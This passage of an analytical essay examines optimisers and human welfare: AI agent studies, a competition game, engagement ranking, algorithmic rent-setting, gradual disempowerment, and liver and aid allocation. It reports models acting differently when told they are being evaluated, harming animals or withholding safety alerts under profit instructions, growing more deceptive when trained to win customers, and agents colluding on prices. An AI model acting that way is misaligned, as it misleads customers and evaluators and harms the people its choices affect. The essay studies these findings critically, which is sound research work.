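A simulation can show that a model will choose a harmful option under some instructions, but not how often real companies write such instructions, how often their agents face such choices, or whether a colleague or a payment system would stop the harm in time. Models may also behave differently when a scenario appears to be a test. In HarvestBench, the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 drove over fell from 19 to 10 per cent when it was told that it was being evaluated. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change.

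None of the five studies gave human managers the same tasks and targets as the models, so it is hard to say whether replacing a manager with GPT-5 would make workers safer. The human participants in ManagerBench only rated how harmful and realistic the scenarios were. All five studies also changed only a model's instructions or circumstances. Training a model to succeed commercially could have a larger effect. El and Zou, whom Li and colleagues cite, found that models trained to win over audiences became more deceptive.

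A company that already uses an agent to sort incident reports could repeat the board-alert experiment on real cases. It would add a profit objective to the agent's instructions for a random half of the reports, then have safety experts judge a sample from each half without knowing which instructions the agent had received. The sample would need to include reports the agent had not passed on, because some of those may have warranted an alert. About 175 reports in each half would usually be enough to detect a drop in alerts as large as the one in the simulation. The company could also give some of the reports to human staff with the same two sets of instructions. Finding out whether fewer alerts led to more injuries would take far more reports and probably several years.

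For agents that buy and sell, auditors could compare statements in outgoing messages with payment and delivery records, as in the vending-machine study. Records of when staff overruled an agent would show how much harm they prevented. A company could also test the one-sentence ban on sham sales by adding it to the agents' instructions in half of its branches and auditing all of them a year later. By then each agent might have many pages of operating instructions, and in HarvestBench four lines of such instructions were enough to weaken a moral instruction.

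## Does competition pull optimisers toward human welfare or away from it?

A company that forbids its AI agents to mislead customers may lose sales to a rival that allows it, but it may also gain customers once people learn which company they can trust. Defenders of profit rely on the second effect and expect a firm that does harm to damage its reputation and lose business to rivals, while critics expect the firm that avoids harm to lose business. Both effects exist, and a simple game between two firms shows when each is stronger.

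### Two firms and a shortcut

Two firms sell the same kind of lamp to 100 customers a month. Each has a program that chooses how to make it. A carefully made lamp costs $14 to make and sells for $20. A shortcut cuts the cost to $12, and a firm that takes it charges $17 to win customers from its rival. Each lamp made with the shortcut also does an average of $8 of harm. If both firms make the same choice, they share the customers equally. If they choose differently, 90 customers buy whichever lamp they think is the better deal.

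The table shows one firm's monthly profit. In the first two columns, customers compare only prices. In the last two, they know about the harm and will suffer it themselves, so a careless lamp in effect costs them $25.

| The firm's choice | Price only, rival careful | Price only, rival careless | Harm seen and borne, rival careful | Harm seen and borne, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $300 | $60 | $300 | $540 |
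| Careless | $450 | $250 | $50 | $250 |

When customers compare only prices, the shortcut earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore take it and earn $250 each, although each would earn $300 if both were careful. If only one firm is careful, it earns $60. When the harm falls on customers and they can see it, being careful earns a firm more whatever its rival does, so competition leads both firms to be careful.

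The result depends on both conditions. If the shortcut gives buyers electric shocks only after several years, they bear the harm without foreseeing it. If it releases fumes over a village near the factory, buyers may know about it and still prefer the cheaper lamp. These are the same gaps in information and prices that make the first welfare theorem fail.

Some buyers will pay more to spare a stranger harm. If at least 42 of the 100 buyers in the game always choose the careful firm, being careful pays best whatever the rival does. If fewer than 40 do, the shortcut pays best. At 41, each firm does best by copying the other, so both could end up being careful or both could end up taking the shortcut. A law against the shortcut would work with any number of such buyers, and both firms have reason to welcome it, since each would earn $50 more than when both take the shortcut.

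Reputation can have the same effect if the harm comes to light soon enough. A firm that secretly takes the shortcut against a careful rival gains $150 a month. Suppose that after exposure it earns $50 a month instead of $300. If the secret lasts a year, the lower earnings cancel the gain in about seven months. If it lasts ten years, they take six years to cancel it, by which time the managers who chose the shortcut may have left. Before exposure, a program that learns from monthly sales would receive only evidence that the shortcut works.

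The game leaves out firms with no rivals, which might take the same shortcut and keep the savings, so competition isn't the only cause of such harm. The game also treats the number of buyers who care about strangers as fixed, but some critics think markets make people care less.

### Mice and markets

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested that idea with mice in *Morals and Markets* (2013). The mice were left over from research and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them, so a participant who chose to save one really did save it.

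In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between saving a mouse and taking €10, and 46 per cent took the money. Others traded, with sellers in charge of a mouse each and buyers holding €20 each. If a buyer and a seller agreed how to split the money, the seller's mouse died. The share of sellers willing to accept €10 or less was 72 per cent when one buyer faced one seller, and 76 per cent in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, learn from one another that trading is normal, and tell themselves that somebody else will do the deal if they refuse.

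Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir questioned this explanation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). When they repeated the comparison, they found a similar gap. But the traders had many rounds in which to strike a deal, and so more chances to give up their moral objections, while people deciding alone chose only once. In additional tests, they found that repetition, not trading, made people behave less morally.

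Either explanation could matter for how companies behave, since managers make similar choices repeatedly. But if repetition is the cause, an agency that makes thousands of decisions outside any market has the same problem, and shielding it from competition won't help.

Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and many co-authors ran a much larger study, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). To avoid relying on a single design, they invited research teams to propose experiments, picked 45 of the 95 proposals at random, and ran them online with 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If half of people behave well without competition, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 47 per cent. The gap between lone participants and paired sellers in the mouse experiment is roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

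Results also varied across the designs by more than chance would explain. The spread of true effects was about 1.6 times the typical sampling error, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations with about 400 people per design. If so, perhaps three in ten reasonable experiments with enough participants would find that competition improves behaviour. The mouse result is therefore a poor guide to markets in general.

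This evidence weakens one criticism of competition but doesn't change the result of the lamp game. In that game, the careless firm takes 90 customers because buyers reward its lower price, even though nobody becomes less moral. A drop of three percentage points in the share of caring buyers would matter only if the market were already close to the tipping point.

### What people click on and what they want

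A social media platform usually ranks posts by *engagement*, the clicks, replies and viewing time that its program predicts. This can promote posts that users would rather not have seen, because people often stop to look at them. Competition may not correct the problem, even though users see every post, bear at least some of the harm themselves, and can leave for another site.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

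The table shows how the program's choices differed from the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the program's choices slightly better, so engagement has some value as a proxy for what they want. But for political tweets, the program selected angrier material that users wanted less. Its selection also worsened users' feelings about people on the other side of politics by 0.17 standard deviations.

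One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. The new list was less angry and partisan than the engagement list, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. A better objective therefore had to include more than each user's wishes, since people may be happy to read insults aimed at others.

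The study doesn't show lasting damage. It covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. In separate experiments, researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. Those experiments couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce angrier posts because the ranking program rewards such posts.

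Milli and colleagues studied one platform, so they couldn't compare markets with more and less competition. But they cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which engagement ranking led people to spend more time on the site than the newest-first list did. Platforms sell that time to advertisers, so a platform that switched to a calmer feed would probably lose revenue before it learned whether satisfied users stayed longer. Twitter users could already choose the newest-first list. A rival could also offer a better feed, but it would have to persuade people to leave a site their friends use.

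### Training a model to sell

In the lamp game, somebody had to think of the shortcut. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether a language model would find one by itself if its developers trained it only to beat a competitor. The study used two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and real descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon.

The model wrote two sales pitches for each product. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different life stories, each of whom chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the model throughout to stay truthful, and GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product.

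According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The full sales results show why both figures need explaining.

| Model and training | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
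| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which the trained Llama's 56.3 per cent win rate exceeded an even split, so it doesn't measure sales in the ordinary sense. The 14.0 is a relative increase in deceptive pitches, from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3 raised deception by only 5.7 per cent.

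Qwen's results fit poorly with the idea that a model becomes more successful by becoming less honest. Its deception rate rose by about half, but it won hardly any more contests than before. Perhaps the training just made its writing more boastful.

Results on the other tasks were just as uneven. When the models were trained to win engagement for posts about the news, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, while Llama's fell under both methods. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with customers and voters described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 per cent on average. Populist language in election messages also rose, but disinformation in those messages did not change on average.

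The training made the pitches more persuasive to real people. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that training with a simulated audience can be useful. It doesn't show that people preferred those pitches because of the false claims, which only a small minority of the pitches contained.

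The most important detail here is that the simulated customers read the pitches but never handled the product. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer who found it was hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review. The simulation had no returns, reviews or repeat customers, so it tested competition only where customers can't see the harm, which is where the lamp game also predicts trouble. A useful follow-up would let customers check the facts after buying and train the model on refunds as well as sales. El and Zou think that real users might penalise invented claims.

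Suppliers can also block some shortcuts. When El and Zou tried to train a model on election messages through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the job, but they met no similar barrier for sales.

### Software that sets rents

Competition sometimes protects people, and an optimiser can make more money by weakening it. Suppose two landlords own 100 flats each and fill 97 of them at $1,000 a month. If one raises the rent to $1,050, eight tenants leave, three for the other landlord's empty flats and five for homes elsewhere, and the landlord's income falls from $97,000 to $93,450. If both raise the rent together, each loses only two tenants and collects $99,750, but the remaining tenants pay more and four more flats stand empty.

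The AI agents in the vending-machine simulation had to email one another to propose such a deal, but landlords who use the same pricing software may not need to communicate. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents, and for years the programs used private data from competing landlords.

The software can also make the market work better. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, found that buildings using such software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. Lower rents in a slump fill flats that a slower landlord would leave empty. But a model of landlords acting together fitted the rents better than one in which each maximised its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim put the cost of coordination at about $25 per flat a month. White House economists estimated in December 2024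 that it was $70 a month for tenants in affected buildings. Both figures rely on a model of what rents would otherwise have been, so the difference between them gives a fair idea of how uncertain they are.

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added some of the country's largest landlords as defendants. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing or paying the department a fine. It accepted limits on its use of competing landlords' private data, including a rule that any such data used to train its models be at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents, and to have a monitor check its compliance. More than two dozen landlords separately agreed to pay tenants over $140 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest landlord among them.

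The settlement largely separates the software's two effects. A landlord can still use a program that reacts quickly to its own empty flats, but not one that relies on competitors' recent private data. Old data may still help landlords coordinate rents, though, and public listings reveal most asking rents anyway. Researchers could compare rents before and after the change, in neighbourhoods where many landlords use the software and in those where few do. If coordination added $25 or more to monthly rents, rents in the first group should fall relative to the second.

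### If firms no longer need people

Reputation aside, firms have so far had to treat people tolerably because they need workers and customers. A factory can't run without staff, so its owners have to pay them and take their strikes seriously. The staff spend their wages, which gives other firms a reason to make what those workers want. Governments tax those wages, so they need a population healthy and educated enough to earn them.

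Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could undo this arrangement without a sudden disaster, an AI rebellion or a company that wishes anyone harm. If programs do most jobs more cheaply than people, firms that keep human staff lose ground to firms that don't, as the careful lamp-maker did. People then have less to spend and less to withhold, so companies and governments have less reason to serve them. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others, because economic power influences culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. They call this process *gradual disempowerment* and think it could become irreversible.

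An optimiser that allocates by willingness to pay serves people only as far as they have money, and most people earn that money by working. Labourers in Bengal starved when their wages no longer bought enough rice, while the market still supplied those who could pay.

The most direct reply is that people would still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay in an online debate about the argument, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that the income from machines goes to their human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give people the money. The essay concedes that wealth would become much more concentrated, so the reply shows only that some humans would keep economic power.

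Taxes could in principle deal with the rest. Suppose 90 workers share $6 million a year in wages and ten owners receive $4 million. Automation doubles the total to $20 million, but wages fall to $2 million while the owners' income rises to $18 million. A tax of about 22 per cent on the owners' income would replace the $4 million the workers lost and still leave the owners with $14 million, so the change passes Kaldor's test. As with the river and the waste site, passing the test doesn't oblige anyone to pay compensation, and these workers could no longer press for it by threatening to stop work.

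Owners may also lose control of what they own. Another essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares capital owners to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who began with most of the wealth but lost influence to the people running the new industries. A reader objected that land is still valuable and that some Americans live comfortably on rents today. Both can be true, since a family can stay rich for generations while other people make the important decisions. That loss of power would hardly be a humanitarian disaster unless those decision-makers later took the family's land.

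### Votes without work

Voters don't need jobs to pass a law. Retired people in rich democracies show that a group can do well without working, since governments there spend a large share of their budgets on pensions and health care for them. But taxes on workers fund most of that spending, and most pensioners think they earned the money, so their example doesn't show how voters would fare if hardly anyone had a job.

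Oil states partly resemble an economy that doesn't need people's work, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil wealth makes governments less democratic, partly because rulers who don't need taxes can ignore taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 reported no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people after the economy stops needing their work, so it is important to build them beforehand.

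In a smaller test, Alaska's voters kept a public payment going but didn't fully protect it when money was short. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half. Voters were angry, the dividend became a main issue in the next election for governor, and a candidate who promised full payments won. Since then, the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula called for.

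Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and his co-authors describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that would slow it down. He argues that people who expect to lose their jobs organise, strike, vote for new parties and demand laws. Their response may even come before the technology does, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks major conflict is more likely than a quiet decline.

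He is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and some of its usual tools depend on employers needing human labour. A strike costs an employer little if programs can do the work. If Jedlička is right about timing, resistance would be most effective early, while companies still need their staff. But people may see little reason to act then, because the losses are still small.

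### Signs that the tie is weakening

A falling share of national income going to wages would be an obvious early sign, but it could mislead, because the share also falls when house prices and rents rise, and a country could replace wages with generous dividends. Researchers should look at how much income people have after taxes and benefits, especially people with neither jobs nor property, and at where that income comes from.

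If firms sell more to other firms and automated buyers and less to ordinary households, they have less reason to care what households want. The share of new products and investment aimed at the poorer half of customers would show this shift sooner than total consumption, which a few very rich people can keep high.

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If governments come to rely on a few AI companies for revenue instead, researchers could check whether new laws still follow public opinion when those companies object. They would need to compare the same kinds of law before and after the change, because companies already win many disagreements with the public over laws.

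The most direct evidence would come from places and industries that automate first. For example, researchers could compare strikes at ports where machines move most of the containers with strikes at other ports, to see whether dockworkers at the automated ports still win better terms. Counting settlements would be misleading, since unions may stop calling strikes they expect to lose. It would be better to track pay and conditions at each port for several years before and after automation, and to include former dockworkers who can no longer strike because they don't have a job there.

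## Allocation systems built to serve need

In Britain, patients can't outbid one another for a donated liver, and transplant centres don't compete for money, as *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes. Since 2018, a program designed to save lives has ranked most of the adults waiting for a liver. The United Nations' World Food Programme and the government of Togo have also used optimisers to help people in need. If these systems also treat some people badly, removing the profit motive isn't enough to prevent such treatment.

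### How the program ranks liver patients

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for allocating donor livers. Allocating by *need*, as most countries do, gives the liver to the person most likely to die soon without a transplant. Allocating by *utility* gives it to the person who would live longest with the new liver, and allocating by *benefit* gives it to the person whose life the transplant would lengthen most.

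Britain chose to allocate livers from deceased donors by transplant benefit. In 2013 the health service asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building statistical models from past records, then simulating each method on patients whose records had not been used to build the models. In the simulations, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life.

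When a liver becomes available, the program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated survival over the next five years with that liver, minus their estimated survival over the same period if they stay on the waiting list. Each estimate is the expected number of days alive, calculated by adding up the probabilities that the patient is alive on each of the 1,826 days. A patient with 1,600 expected days with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000.

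The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), bases the score on 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, including age, blood tests and the size of any tumour. The highest scorer gets the first offer, but a surgeon can decline it. Some patients with sudden liver failure or other special needs come before anyone the program ranks.

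### Five years and no more

The program counts only five years of survival because its designers had little data beyond that, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. In a hypothetical example, two patients need the same liver, and for simplicity their lifespans are known.

| | Leila, aged 30 | Frank, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
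| Years of life with the transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Years gained | 27 | 11 |
| Years counted with the transplant | 5 | 5 |
| Gain that the program counts | 2 | 4 |

Leila would gain more than twice as many years as Frank, but the program offers him the liver. Counting ten years would not change this, since Leila would score 7 and Frank 9. She would outscore him only if the program counted more than 14 years, and predictions that far ahead would be much less reliable.

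The cap also makes the score less a measure of benefit and, in practice, mostly a ranking of how soon people would die on the list. Nearly everyone who gets a transplant lives through most of the next five years, so predicted survival with a transplant barely differs between patients. The model predicted a median of 1,599 days with a transplant for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones, compared with 263 and 861 days without one.

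Age is one of the inputs to the score, although the scheme appears to rank patients by need. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer even if their liver disease was milder than the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach that score. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not prioritise patients by age.

Putting Frank first may be reasonable. He has a year to live and Leila has three, so if another liver arrives within a few months, both can survive. But if patients like Frank keep joining the list, Leila stays behind them until her disease is severe enough to give her priority, or until she is too ill for surgery. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however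 ill they are.

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, because people who can safely wait should wait longer. But the score has no term for how miserable the wait can be. One patient in the joint statement spent more than three years on the list, and by the second year was too ill to work or do much besides nap on the sofa.

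Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, questioned results that could rank a patient with liver cancer below an otherwise similar patient without it. This may be because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to leave the waiting list when they get a transplant or become too ill for one, so few die while on it. The cancer patients who stay longest mostly have slow-growing tumours, so a model trained on the list's records will underestimate how dangerous the disease is.

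### What the reviews found

The seven patient groups accept that the scheme has reduced deaths on the waiting list, but the official figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show what the scheme achieved. Survival a year after the operation did not change significantly.

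The health service updated the score's underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped giving weight to whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. It also made a change intended to help cancer patients, but in April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether that had worked.

A fuller review followed, and its draft of September 2025 recommended a score based on need, with age no longer used as an unadjusted factor. The reviewers also proposed considering quality of life, letting patients appeal against their priority, and publishing a calculator so that people could work out their own scores. PSC Support, which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts, welcomed most of this in its response, *NLOS*, but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

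The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, who is now helping to replace the score, had co-written the letter about its implausible results.

Doctors have had some room to correct the program's choices because it covers only livers from donors whose brain has stopped working. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the nearest centre decides who gets the liver. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants during the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its members and wants the centres to keep this discretion until a new system has been shown to work.

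### Feeding more people for the same money

The World Food Programme has a simpler task in one respect, because food is divisible and people's nutritional needs are fairly well known. Its optimiser, Optimus, searches for the cheapest way to supply an operation while meeting nutritional targets. In *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (2021), Koen Peters, Sérgio Silva and colleagues describe how the model chooses the foods, suppliers and routes together, and whether to give people food or cash. A planner who chose the foods first and arranged the shipping separately could easily miss a combination that is cheaper overall.

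In an invented example, a kilogram of rice costs $0.50 delivered and contains 3,600 calories and 70 grams of protein. A kilogram of lentils costs $1.00 and contains 3,500 calories and 250 grams of protein. The program must supply 2,100 calories per person per day as cheaply as possible.

| Requirement | Rice | Lentils | Protein | Cost per person | People fed for a day with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
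| Calories only | 583 g | 0 g | 41 g | $0.29 | 3.43 million |
| Calories and 53 g of protein | 518 g | 67 g | 53 g | $0.33 | 3.07 million |

Without the protein requirement, the ration contains only rice. Adding the requirement gives each recipient enough protein, but the same money feeds about 360,000 fewer people. The optimiser can find the cheapest ration that meets a standard, but the agency has to decide whether the standard is worth feeding fewer people.

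Peters and colleagues reported that in Iraq the model cut operating costs by 12 per cent while supplying 98 per cent of the nutritional targets. A later article by many of the same people, *UN World Food Programme* (2022), put the savings from the agency's analytical tools at more than $150 million, which it equated with a year's support for two million people, or about $75 each.

Agency staff and academics who worked with them wrote both articles. They had the best access to the data, but also an interest in the tools' success. Any estimate of savings depends on what planners would have done without the model, and the easiest comparison is with an old plan that an experienced planner might have improved anyway. An independent team could test the estimates by having planners design several operations by hand before seeing the model's plans. It could then check whether the food arrived and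 whether people ate it, since families may sell lentils to pay for fuel.

The optimiser takes the number of people to feed and the available money as inputs, so people make the largest decisions before it runs. In 2023, when donations fell short, the World Food Programme stopped helping about 10 million people in Afghanistan. A better supply plan might have allowed it to keep helping some of them, but someone would still have had to decide whether to drop people or give everyone less.

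### Finding poor people by phone

In 2020 Togo's government started an emergency cash programme called Novissi. The government had no register of poor households from which to identify recipients, and the pandemic made it hard to visit people at home. Novissi first paid informal workers, mostly around the capital, and then expanded to rural areas with money from the charity GiveDirectly.

Emily Aiken and colleagues helped design the rural phase and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Satellite images and survey data identified the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). The researchers then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about what they consumed and trained a model to predict consumption from patterns such as when people made calls and how they used mobile money. Novissi paid people in those cantons whose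 predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. Women got about $15 a month and men about $13, for five months.

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone method with others by *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest people who would not get the money. With enough money for the poorest 29 per cent of phone subscribers, the phone method missed about 53 per cent of the people it should have reached. The best geographic method missed about 59 per cent, and choosing at random would have missed 71 per cent.

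Across the programmes studied, the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic options the government had considered. A full register of households would have been more accurate, but Togo didn't have one; the phone method would have made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than such a register. The system was a modest improvement on the realistic alternatives, but it still missed about half of the people it was meant to reach. As with the hospital program that used cost as a proxy for sickness, relying on a proxy meant that some people didn't get help they needed, but here the developers measured the errors against a consumption survey and published them.

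The 53 per cent figure also covers only people with phones. A national survey from 2018 and 2019 found that about 85 per cent of households had a phone, but about 65 per cent of individuals did. If ownership among the poorest was also 65 per cent, the method could have identified at most 31 per cent of them, even if every phone owner had registered. Others lacked the voter card they needed or never heard about the programme.

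*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, by Aiken and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in which people who received Novissi payments had better food security and mental health than people who hadn't been paid yet. Predictions based on phone data did not detect these improvements. A government that relied on its own phone-based predictions to judge Novissi would have concluded that the programme had failed, so it still needed to survey people.

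### Lives, years or the worst off

Better data would reduce many of these errors, but even perfect predictions would not determine whether Leila or Frank should get the liver. Leila should get it if the aim is to gain the most years of life, and Frank should get it if the aim is to help whoever would die soonest without a transplant.

Giving priority to the worse off doesn't resolve this, because Frank has less time left but Leila has had less life so far. If she dies at 33, she will have lived only about half as long as he already has. The health economist Alan Williams defended giving weight to life already lived. His *fair innings* argument holds that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life and that someone who has already had one has a weaker claim to more. A designer who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off in a social welfare function must first decide whether to consider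 people's whole lives or only their futures.

Counting lives can also conflict with counting years. Suppose surgeons could give the whole liver to Leila or split it between two people aged 70, who would gain eight years each. Splitting it would save one more life but add only 16 years in total, compared with 27 for Leila. One reason to count years is that someone who dies at 30 usually loses more than someone who dies at 80. But ranking patients by years gained will often put disabled people last if their condition shortens their lives, which adds to a disadvantage they already have. That is hard to reconcile with the humanitarian idea that every life counts equally.

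The British scheme uses a lottery to guarantee a small group of patients some liver offers without anyone having to weigh symptoms such as itching against days of life. These patients have conditions that make them miserable but are unlikely to kill them soon, so a score based on survival would nearly always rank them low. For each liver, the program chooses at random between their list and the main one, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing theirs. Of 4,910 livers in NHS Blood and Transplant's count, 491 went to that list first.

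For individuals on the main list, the program goes to the other extreme and calculates scores to five decimal places. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first. Scores are measured in days, so the fifth decimal place represents less than a second of predicted life. No survival model is nearly that accurate, so there is good reason to draw lots when scores are very close, as in the clinic.

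### Should the numbers count?

The American philosopher John Taurek thought lotteries should be used much more widely. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between the one and the five, though most people would save the five.

Taurek argued that nobody suffers five deaths, because each of the six stands to lose only their own life. That loss is as bad for the one as for any of the five. A coin toss gives everybody an equal chance. Taurek also argued that if the drug belonged to the one, he could keep it without wronging the others. If the five had a claim that everyone must recognise as stronger, the owner would have to recognise it too, so Taurek concluded that they have no such claim.

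The main reply, which Frances Kamm developed and Scanlon adopted, lets numbers matter without adding different people's losses together. Suppose the drug could save either Ivy or Omar. Their claims are equal, so a coin toss is fair. Now suppose that saving Omar would also save Grace. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Grace's presence has made no difference, and she could object that the rescuer is treating her life as if it weren't at stake. Omar's claim already balances Ivy's, so Grace's should break the tie.

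Critics answer that Grace's claim breaks the tie only when combined with Omar's, which seems to involve adding claims together after all. Some prefer a weighted lottery that gives the five a five-in-six chance and the one a one-in-six chance. In Taurek's case, saving the five saves five lives, the weighted lottery saves 4.3 on average, and the coin toss saves three on average. The tie-breaking argument is convincing when everyone faces death, because ignoring Grace is hard to justify to her. It doesn't help the television viewers in Scanlon's example, since none of their complaints could balance Jones's.

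Surgeons can divide some livers between a child and an adult. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant requires them to do so if a suitable child needs the smaller part, even when another adult needs the whole organ. Splitting the liver saves two people instead of one, although the rule may also reflect special concern for children. The most urgent patients can still receive a whole liver.

### Who chose, and who could object

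In all three systems, experts and officials made the main choices, but the people affected had very different opportunities to influence them.

| System | Who set the main aim | How affected people took part | What they could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK liver score | A working group within the health service | Meetings with patient groups, then a survey and webinars in 2025 | Access to the list, through a national panel, with appeals over ranking recommended in 2025 |
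| World Food Programme optimiser | Agency planners and nutrition experts | No direct role in setting the targets | Problems with deliveries, but not the model's targets |
| Novissi | The government, with researchers and GiveDirectly | Survey answers used to train the model | Problems with registration or payment, through a helpline |

The Togolese subscribers who told researchers what they consumed helped train the model, but they did not choose its purpose or decide whether Novissi should pay more people a smaller amount. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Zoe Kahn and colleagues interviewed villagers about the programme and found that their privacy concerns differed from those of experts, but the interviews took place after the launch.

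An appeal would also have been difficult. A woman whose phone records resembled those of someone better off could not see what had counted against her, and proving that she was poor would have required the home visit the system was meant to avoid. Random checks on people the model had rejected would have found some of these mistakes without waiting for complaints.

British patients were in a much stronger position, with charities that could read technical papers and doctors who published criticism of the score. Even so, the recommendation that patients be able to appeal against their ranking came more than seven years after the scheme's launch. The health service has since recruited patient partners for the committees that advise on each organ, and according to Manas's bulletin, a committee now has no quorum without them. So they can question a cap or a weight before it takes effect, though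 they will have to speak for patients as different as Leila and Frank.
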